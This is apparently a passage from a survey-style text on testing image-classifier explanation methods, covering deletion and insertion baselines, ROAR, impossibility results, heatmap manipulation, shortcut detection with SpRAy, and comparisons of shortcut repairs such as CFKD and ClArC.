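The deletion test checks whether the score falls when the highest-ranked pixels disappear. The tester replaces pixels with a baseline value, from most to least important according to the heatmap, and adds up the scores recorded after each step. A low total is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from an image containing only the baseline value and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

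Both tests require a baseline value to replace pixels with, and the choice can determine the result. For example, a model that scores a two-pixel image as $f = 3p + q$ gives 2.4 when $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$. Replacing $p$ with black (0) lowers the score by 1.5, and replacing $q$ with black lowers it by 0.9, so $p$ seems more important. If the baseline is mid-grey (0.5) instead, replacing $p$ changes nothing because it is already mid-grey, while replacing $q$ lowers the score by 0.4, so $q$ seems more important.

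| Order of replacement | Scores with black | Deletion total | Scores with mid-grey | Deletion total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, then $q$ | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 2.4, 2.0 | 4.4 |
| $q$, then $p$ | 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 2.0, 2.0 | 4.0 |

A heatmap that ranks $p$ first wins the test when the test's baseline is black but loses when it is mid-grey. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, 0.9)$ with a black baseline, which wins the black test, and $(0, 0.4)$ with a mid-grey baseline, which wins the grey test. For this model, the winning heatmap is the one made with the same baseline as the test.

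Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, analyse linear models in general. They prove that when the tester replaces pixels with black, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value all give the best possible order. When the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. The direction of this second result appears to be wrong, because such noise is positive on average, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. In the example, the best order would start with the smaller weight. Their broader point, that the two tests can favour different orders, still holds because the effect of blackening a pixel depends on its weight and its value, while the effect of added noise depends only on its weight.

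The same instability appeared in a real network. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their baselines included black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed with the baseline.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a bad reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the distance between their features and those of the nearest training image. Insertion begins with a picture that contains only the baseline, and a method scores well if it makes the picture resemble the training data within a few steps. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the image was still fairly normal. With a vision transformer, deletion was just as unstable and insertion became slightly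 unstable too. Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 baselines, and the ranking still depended on the baseline.

### A blank image for each network

A good baseline would remove the evidence in a region without making the image unusual for the network. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. The network even made high-confidence predictions for images containing only the baseline.

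An image generator could fill the deleted area realistically, but it might restore the evidence the tester removed. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow around it. A heatmap that is true to the model marks the snow, the tester deletes it, and the generator paints in more snow to match the rest of the scene. The network's score for husky stays high, so the heatmap fails the test even though it was correct.

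Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that brings all the final layer's inputs as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constant terms affect the scores. During the search, they keep the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and change only how the frequencies line up, which keeps the image closer to ordinary photographs. This baseline removed more information than existing ones that were equally unlike ordinary photographs.

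This improves the trade-off but does not remove it. Picard and colleagues concede that the search may not find the best image. Each network also gets its own baseline, so comparing the deletion scores of two networks partly compares their baselines. And an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral in pieces, since a patch of it pasted into an X-ray still has edges.

Even with a perfect baseline, deletion would use only the order of the pixels. For the X-ray with a lesion and two markers, the attributions $(2,0,0)$ and $(2,0.5,0.5)$ both rank the lesion first and leave the markers tied. If the tester breaks the tie the same way, both get the same deletion score, although only the second shows that the markers matter. A good deletion score shows that removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the model's score under that baseline, but not that the lower-ranked pixels are irrelevant.

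### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the drop in accuracy in a deletion test comes from unfamiliar images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

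One test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester takes the pixels that the heatmaps rank highest, replaces them with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates better heatmaps.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. They gave both tests the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

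On three photo datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse. Two variants that use noisy copies of the image did much better than random. One averages the squared gradients over the copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

But the final accuracy comes from a different network than the one the heatmaps explain. For the pneumonia classifier that responds only to the hospital marker, a truthful heatmap is bright in the corner. If we remove the corner from every image and retrain, the new network can learn to use the lungs and still reach 95% accuracy. The truthful heatmap then gets a bad score because accuracy didn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and redundant evidence. They expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once enough pixels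 have been removed, but here that would happen only after the test had removed the lungs as well. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about the key features of the dataset than about the particular model.

ROAR can also give a good score to a heatmap that contains less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels in photographs of birds without using any heatmap. The retrained network was 71.0% accurate when they removed scattered pixels, but 28.2% accurate when they removed a single random rectangle. A rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, while the neighbours of a scattered pixel usually reveal what was there.

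A blurry heatmap produces something closer to a solid block, so Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps of several methods and ran ROAR again. The scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce distortions of this kind. The blur used only the heatmap, so it could not have added any information about the network. The comparisons are not independent, and some of the differences were small, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found a hint of the same effect. Smoothing one method's heatmaps brought its ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth to begin with.

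Song and colleagues also give an extreme case in which each image has two pixels: the label always equals the first, and the second is random. A fixed heatmap that marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets the best possible ROAR score. A good score therefore shows that the marked pixels carry information about the label that the rest of the image can't replace, but not that the network used them.

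### Images with known parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. It uses computer-generated birds of 50 species, which differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, and such a bird counts as any species that has all its remaining parts. Because the training images include birds without beaks, the drop in the network's score when a beak is removed is a reasonable measure of how much the beak mattered.

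The main faithfulness check sums a heatmap's values over each part and tests whether these sums correlate with the drops in the model's score when each part is removed. Other checks test whether the marked parts are enough to preserve the model's answer, and whether heatmaps for different species highlight the parts that belong to each species. Hesse and colleagues applied the checks to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

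Hesse and colleagues point out that removing one part at a time measures importance correctly only if the parts act separately. For the X-ray with two markers, this method would give $(2,0,0)$ as the true importance scores. They accept this limitation because most explanations score each feature separately, so they think it is too early to test for joint effects.

Knowing how the images were made doesn't reveal what the network learned from them either. Several combinations of parts may each be enough to identify a species, and a network needs only one. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, therefore set the weights of some networks by hand so they know the mechanism exactly. Each network does one simple thing, such as letting one input cancel another or computing a logical OR. Lee and colleagues compare this to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time.

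Even when we know how a network works, we still have to choose what counts as a correct attribution. The two markers in the X-ray form a logical OR, since either one alone adds the full point. Occlusion gives them 0 each and the Shapley value gives them 0.5 each, and the network's weights don't determine which is right. The hand-built networks in *XAI-Units* also work on tables of numbers, while its image tests use trained networks. These tests place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and count attributions as correct if they fall on the object, which assumes that the network ignored the background. Using an expert's outline of a tumour to test faithfulness has the same problem, because the outline shows where the evidence is but the model may have used something else.

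Success on such images shows that a method can recover a particular kind of mechanism, but the method may not work on chest X-rays, where disease has no clean outline and can't be removed the way a beak can. Planting a known shortcut in real training images provides a more realistic test.

### An impossibility result

Tests can compare heatmaps, but some questions may be impossible to answer from a heatmap of a given type. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove such a result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

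The question is how the model behaves near the image, for example whether the score rises or falls when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. We can see the problem with a single pixel of value 0.8 and a black baseline. Here are three possible models:

- Model A has the score $f(x) = x$.
- Model B rises with a slope of 4 up to $x = 0.4$ and then falls with a slope of 2.
- Model C rises with a slope of 2 up to $x = 0.4$ and then stays level.

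All three score 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the image, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8 in each. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score in A, lowers it in B and does nothing in C. Any rule that uses only the attribution to answer "rising" or "falling" must treat A and B alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $r$, it is right about A with probability $r$ and about B with probability $1 - r$, so across the two it does no better than guessing.

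Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version under three main conditions. The pixel must be able to vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values the question is about. The models must be flexible enough to bend the way B and C do, and ordinary neural networks are. The result concerns the worst case, because it requires a rule to work for every model of that kind. They also report that the methods can fail on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

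The theorem limits what a user can infer from the result of a method that has both properties, such as integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once.

The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a model behaves. Attributions do reveal the behaviour of a linear model. For very small changes, the gradient gives the effect on the score, which is 1, −2 and 0 for the three models. Someone who knows more about how training shapes the model may also be able to rule out B and C. Anyone who can run the model can make the change and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. This requires knowing what to change, so a heatmap may still help suggest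 where to look.

### Changing the heatmap and keeping the answer

Someone can also make a heatmap misleading on purpose. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is now well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary heatmaps while hardly affecting the prediction.

This is possible because a heatmap can depend on properties of the network that the prediction doesn't reveal. Suppose a network computes the markers' contribution as the brightness of the brighter one, and the two have brightnesses of 0.80 and 0.81. The gradient is then 0 for the first marker and 1 for the second. If we brighten the first marker by 0.02, the score rises by only 0.01, but the gradient is now 1 for the first marker and 0 for the second. In a full image, an attacker can search for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

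$$\lVert E(x+\delta) - T \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2$$

where $E$ is the heatmap and $T$ is the heatmap that the attacker wants. The second term keeps the score close to its original value.

A supplier who trains the network can make a gradient map misleading by altering the model instead of the image. If one corner pixel $k$ is black, with value 0, in every X-ray the hospital takes, adding $10k$ to the score changes no prediction. But the pixel now has a gradient of 10, and on a colour scale that runs up to 10, a marker elsewhere that affects the predictions could look insignificant. Occlusion with a brighter patch would expose this trick, but a black patch would leave $k$ unchanged.

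The supplier can also fool occlusion and LIME by training the network to recognise grey squares and to use the lungs whenever it finds one. The network still uses the marker on ordinary X-rays, but every altered copy suggests that the diagnosis depends on the lungs. The weight-randomisation test would not reveal this, because new weights would still change the heatmap. A tester is more likely to detect the trick by making realistic changes that the supplier didn't anticipate, such as taking X-rays without the marker.

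Picard and colleagues warn that people can choose the baseline of a deletion test to favour a particular explanation method. A supplier may therefore be able to make a method score better without changing the model or the image.

### The use has to justify the test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the dependence on such choices arises because the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified, not because researchers have yet to find the right metric. A heatmap or a set of marked regions doesn't define an exact claim about the model's behaviour, so whoever designs a test must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine them into a score.

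They rewrite eight existing criteria in these terms. Some require the attributions to predict how much the score will change. Others require the score to fall when the marked features disappear. A third group requires the score to stay high when only the marked features remain, or to stay the same when the other features change.

These requirements can conflict even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose the X-ray with the lesion and two markers also has a smudge that adds 0.2, so the full score is 3.2. One explanation highlights the first marker and another highlights the smudge. If we remove the highlighted part, losing the marker doesn't change the score because its copy remains, while losing the smudge lowers the score by 0.2, so the smudge is the better explanation. If we keep only the highlighted part, the marker scores 1 and the smudge scores 0.2, so the marker is better. The first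 test suits someone who wants to know whether cleaning the smudge off this image would change its score, and the second suits a developer who wants to know whether a marker can raise the score.

Hesse and colleagues instead average their measures of completeness, correctness and contrast between classes into one overall score. Lee and colleagues also hope that known mechanisms will make objective comparisons possible. A single agreed metric would let buyers compare methods easily and prevent suppliers from picking whichever test suited them. But an average of 0.7 could mean 0.7 on all three measures, or 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. If the 0.3 is for correctness, a developer checking whether a model relies on a shortcut should not use the method. A single metric would also still depend on the choice of a baseline and a rule for dividing joint effects.

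The position of Shanklin and colleagues fits this evidence better, though not every disagreement is about the purpose. If the user wants to know about familiar images, no purpose justifies an insertion score that comes mostly from unfamiliar ones. Shanklin and colleagues recognise measurement errors as a separate source of disagreement, and they leave ROAR out of their analysis because it changes the model. They also ask testers to report and explain their choices. A tester who does this before seeing the results is less able to find a convenient justification.

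A clear purpose helps to choose the baseline for an explanation, but it may not settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues work through an example from consumer credit. Lenders in the United States have to give the principal reasons when they refuse an application, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by their Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. The notice should explain why the application failed and where it fell short, so the comparison should be with an applicant close to the approval threshold.

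It doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. As with the two hospital markers, correcting only one would then change nothing, and the notice would mention neither.

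## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence?

Explanations have helped to expose several image classifiers that relied on shortcuts. In an early case, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background, so it could easily mistake a husky on snow for a wolf. LIME suited this case well because snow fills a distinct part of the picture and clearly isn't part of the animal.

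*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

A more serious case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such networks with explanation methods and concluded that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks also failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had collected the training data, which created almost ideal conditions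 for networks to learn shortcuts. If most of the positive X-rays come from one source and most of the negative ones from another, any difference between the sources predicts the label.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for such differences in the data. Its detectives are networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

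If a heatmap highlights a copyright tag in pictures of horses, the model may be relying on the tag to recognize them. To confirm this, someone has to remove the tag from those pictures, or add it to other photographs, and check whether the model's answers change.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A heatmap can expose reliance on a tag only if the image contains one, and inspecting the heatmaps for an entire dataset takes too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the steps in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

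SpRAy starts with a heatmap $h_i$ for every image, usually from layer-wise relevance propagation. It then computes how similar each heatmap is to its nearest neighbours:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and sets all other similarities to 0. Suppose we reduce each heatmap to two numbers, the relevance of the animal and the relevance of the corner. Two photographs have $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$, and a third has $(0.1, 0.9)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first two have a similarity of 0.96, while the third has a similarity of only 0.08 and 0.14 to them.

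SpRAy treats the similarities between images as links in a network. From the table of similarities $S$, it computes the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ holds each image's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates. If the images form two groups with no links between them, all images in a group get the same coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can easily find the groups. Someone then looks at the images in each cluster and decides whether the highlighted evidence is appropriate.

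Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a dataset of handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The heatmaps form two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape.

Two cues, such as colour and shape, can lie on the same pixels. In that case, SpRAy can use relevance scores from a hidden layer, where the cues may involve different components. But a person still has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common.

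### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In the famous cases, explanations succeeded in exposing a shortcut, so those cases don't show how often explanations miss one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measured this using shortcuts the researchers had planted. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

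The researchers used hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a cue in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned to rely on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the planted cue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every cue.

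They then compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
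| Spurious and normal networks compared on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The spurious network's heatmaps mark the tag, so they can confirm a suspicion that the network relies on it. But the normal network's heatmaps mark the tag almost as clearly. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network (0.76) than in the spurious one (0.71). Some of the match in the normal network may reflect a small real effect, since a tag can shift a score without changing the answer. Still, an engineer who rejected every network whose heatmaps mark the tag would reject many that hardly use it.

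The heatmaps were unreliable when the planted cue was the blurred background, even for someone who knew about it. TCAV identified the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not indicate a hidden shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also tested influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a tagged image, a spurious network's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones. To find the shortcut this way, the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the results had in common.

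In the final experiment, 200 people rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
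|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so these explanations may have raised some doubt. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount.

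### Could better methods find unknown shortcuts?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues scored the heatmaps. The third row of the first table is meant to show whether untagged images would alert the engineer, and high similarity means that they would not. But Cardozo and colleagues found that an artificial explainer that always marked the right evidence scored 0.991 on this measure, while one that produced random noise scored 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguishes a perfect explanation from a useless one. The values of 0.35 to 0.39 are also hard to interpret. They mean that the heatmaps of the two networks differed, but an engineer would usually have no normal network to compare with and couldn't tell what a difference meant.

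Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on computer-drawn shapes and reserved 30 of each for the final test. On one dataset, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the integrated-gradients heatmaps, depending on the cue. On the other, it was right for at least 98%, even when the image had no planted cue and belonged to an unaffected class, and people saw nothing unusual in the heatmap.

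This shows that heatmaps can contain information that people miss. It doesn't yet give the engineer a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose status was known, and its test networks had the same planted cue. A developer would have to guess the shortcut before training such a classifier.

Counterfactual images may help more than heatmaps, because they show what change would alter the classifier's decision instead of marking where it would occur. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a dependence on size, position or colour, and that they can't highlight the absence of a feature. If a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women, asking for a "not blond" version of a blond woman may produce a blond man. A viewer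 can notice this without already suspecting that gender matters. The dermatologists who audited the skin-lesion classifiers likewise described colour and hair without being told to look for them. But that audit had no complete list of the cues the classifiers used, so we can't know from it how many the dermatologists missed.

SpRAy can also reveal cues that nobody planned. When Delzer and Bender used it on tissue images whose colour differed between two hospitals, it grouped some of them by a black bar across the picture. On photographs of celebrities, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, the cue the researchers had meant to study. Both results suggest shortcuts that arose by chance. But the analysis also missed the planned cues, even though the researchers knew what to look for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cues could reproduce even their successful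 clusters.

### Removing a shortcut

Once a developer has found a shortcut, the most direct repair is to penalise the network for using it. If $M$ is the region that should matter and $\phi_p$ is the attribution for pixel $p$, training can minimise

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_{p \notin M}\phi_p^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The repair is only as good as the attribution. In the X-ray with duplicate markers, the gradient is $(2,0,0)$, so a penalty on the markers' gradients is already zero and gives the network no reason to stop using them.

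Elisha and colleagues trained vision transformers with a penalty of this kind. Their objective rewards relevance on named parts of the object, penalises relevance elsewhere, and keeps the network close to its original answers. They used only 1,500 training photographs, three for each of 500 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points for those classes and 8.0 points for classes not in the training set. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it rose by less than half a point.

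Elisha and colleagues also removed each part of the objective in turn. For one network, the complete method raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%. Accuracy was still 24.1% without the reward for relevance on the object, but only 19.1% without the penalty on the background. Most of the gain on these images therefore came from discouraging the use of the background. Without the third part, the heatmaps matched the object closely but accuracy fell to 18.0%, so a heatmap in the right place is not enough to show that a repair worked.

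Some shortcuts, such as a colour cast, cover the whole image, so highlighting a region can't describe them. Developers can instead look for such a shortcut as a direction $v$ in the network's internal features, as TCAV does. They should compare images with and without the shortcut from the same class, because otherwise the direction may also contain real evidence for the diagnosis. The method RR-ClArC then penalises the squared derivative of the score along $v$ during training, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in that direction.

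P-ClArC changes the features themselves. Like the concept erasure that Canizales and colleagues used, it removes the part of an image's internal point $a$ that lies along $v$. It then adds back the amount found in $z$, the average point for images without the shortcut. If $v$ has length 1, the corrected point is

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + (v \cdot z)\,v$$

If $a = (2,1)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (0.5, 0.25)$, the projection lowers the image's strength along $v$ from 2 to 0.5 and moves the point to $(1.1, -0.2)$. Every image now has the same strength along $v$, so the later layers can't use it to tell images apart. But if real signs of disease also shift points along $v$, the projection removes part of that evidence too. The projection also applies to every class, including any for which the cue is legitimate.

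Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs the training data. Suppose a classifier has learned that a bold watermark means "smiling". To change the classifier's answer for a serious face, an image generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges that the person still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the new picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". After enough such examples, a bold watermark no longer predicts a smile in the training data, so retraining pushes the classifier towards using the mouth.

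The developer doesn't have to name the watermark, and the method can create combinations that are missing from the original data. It also provides a measure of progress, the share of counterfactual images for which the teacher agrees that the class really changed. But the teacher can have many images to judge. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, an expert would have to assess 4,000.

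### Comparing the repairs

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these repairs with two methods that don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the combinations on which the network does badly. Both require information about which images contain the shortcut, as do P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

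The comparison used five datasets:

- Squares, where the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling, where the shortcut is the boldness of a watermark on photographs of faces.
- Blond, where the shortcut is gender.
- Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue and the shortcut is the colour cast of each hospital's images.
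- Follicles, where the task is to classify the maturity of ovarian follicles and the shortcut is their size.

The shortcut occurred naturally in the follicle data. For each of the other datasets, Delzer and Bender made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicted the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, one class had the cue in half of its images and the other in only 2%. The rarest combinations of class and cue had just 8 training images and 2 validation images each.

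Ordinary validation scores did not reveal the problem. On symmetric Camelyon17, the unrepaired network was 99% accurate on the validation images, but only 55.3% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of class and shortcut, and 9.2% accurate on the worst combination. The following table gives the average accuracy across the four combinations, in per cent, when the methods that needed shortcut labels received the correct ones. The means in the last row weight each test equally.

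| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
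| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three explanation-based repairs have the highest means, and CFKD came first in six of the nine tests. Its advantage is much smaller on medical images, where it averages 79.3% across the two Camelyon17 tests and Follicles, compared with 77.6% for Group DRO. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD brought no improvement on average, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

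The set-up also favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with only biased data wouldn't have. DFR had to reuse images from the original training set, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. In most tests, the network already classified those images correctly, so retraining had little to correct. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. Both also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

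In practice, a developer rarely has correct shortcut labels. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce them, the labels were nearly perfect for Squares but unusable for four of the nine tests, including both versions of Blond. The shortcut in Blond is gender, which affects many parts of a face and so doesn't produce one clear pattern in the heatmaps. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on plots of the data. Clear heatmaps didn't guarantee good clusters, which seemed to depend on whether images with the same shortcut had consistent heatmaps that differed from the rest.

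Wrong labels can make a repair harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with the correct labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, which is worse than with no repair. On symmetric Squares, it scored 79.6% with the correct labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's. The two sets of labels were almost identical there, so label quality can't explain the difference.

Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for such fluctuations. The researchers chose among settings by average accuracy on the four combinations. With only two images in a rare combination, one changed answer moves its accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5, so the chosen settings may have scored best by luck. CFKD avoids this by using the teacher's judgements to choose settings, but it then depends on the teacher being right.

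### Why finding nothing proves little

A confirmed shortcut is strong evidence against a model. If adding a hospital tag to an X-ray often changes the diagnosis, the model is using the wrong evidence, however accurate it is overall. Finding no shortcut is much weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the explanation method may have missed one.

Suppose half of all models have a serious shortcut. An investigation finds and confirms the shortcut in 40% of those models, and wrongly reports a shortcut in 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it correctly reports 200 and wrongly reports 10, so about 95% of its reports are correct. It reports no shortcut in the other 790 models, but 300 of them have one. Finding no shortcut therefore only lowers the probability that a model has one from 50% to 38%.

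Confirming a suspicion matters a great deal. If the investigators relied on bright patches in heatmaps and wrongly suspected 30% of the 500 sound models, they would report 150 sound models along with the 200 faulty ones, and only 57% of their reports would be correct.

A model may rely on a shortcut even when its heatmaps highlight the expected areas. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network whose heatmaps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, although experiments pointed to a bias in the data. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results at another hospital don't rule out a shortcut either.

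A negative result is more useful when the developer tests for a particular shortcut. If someone pastes a hospital tag onto 1,000 varied X-rays and none of the model's answers change, the tag is unlikely to decide many diagnoses on similar images. But this test doesn't show whether a model relies on image sharpness, a chest tube or the colour of another hospital's slides.

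## How should explanations be tested for a real use?

Suppose a developer has built a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Most pedestrians in the training images were on marked crossings, so the detector may have learned to rely on the white stripes as well as the person. It could then miss someone who crosses elsewhere. The developer wants to use heatmaps to check for this fault before each release, but must first find out whether heatmaps are good enough at revealing it.

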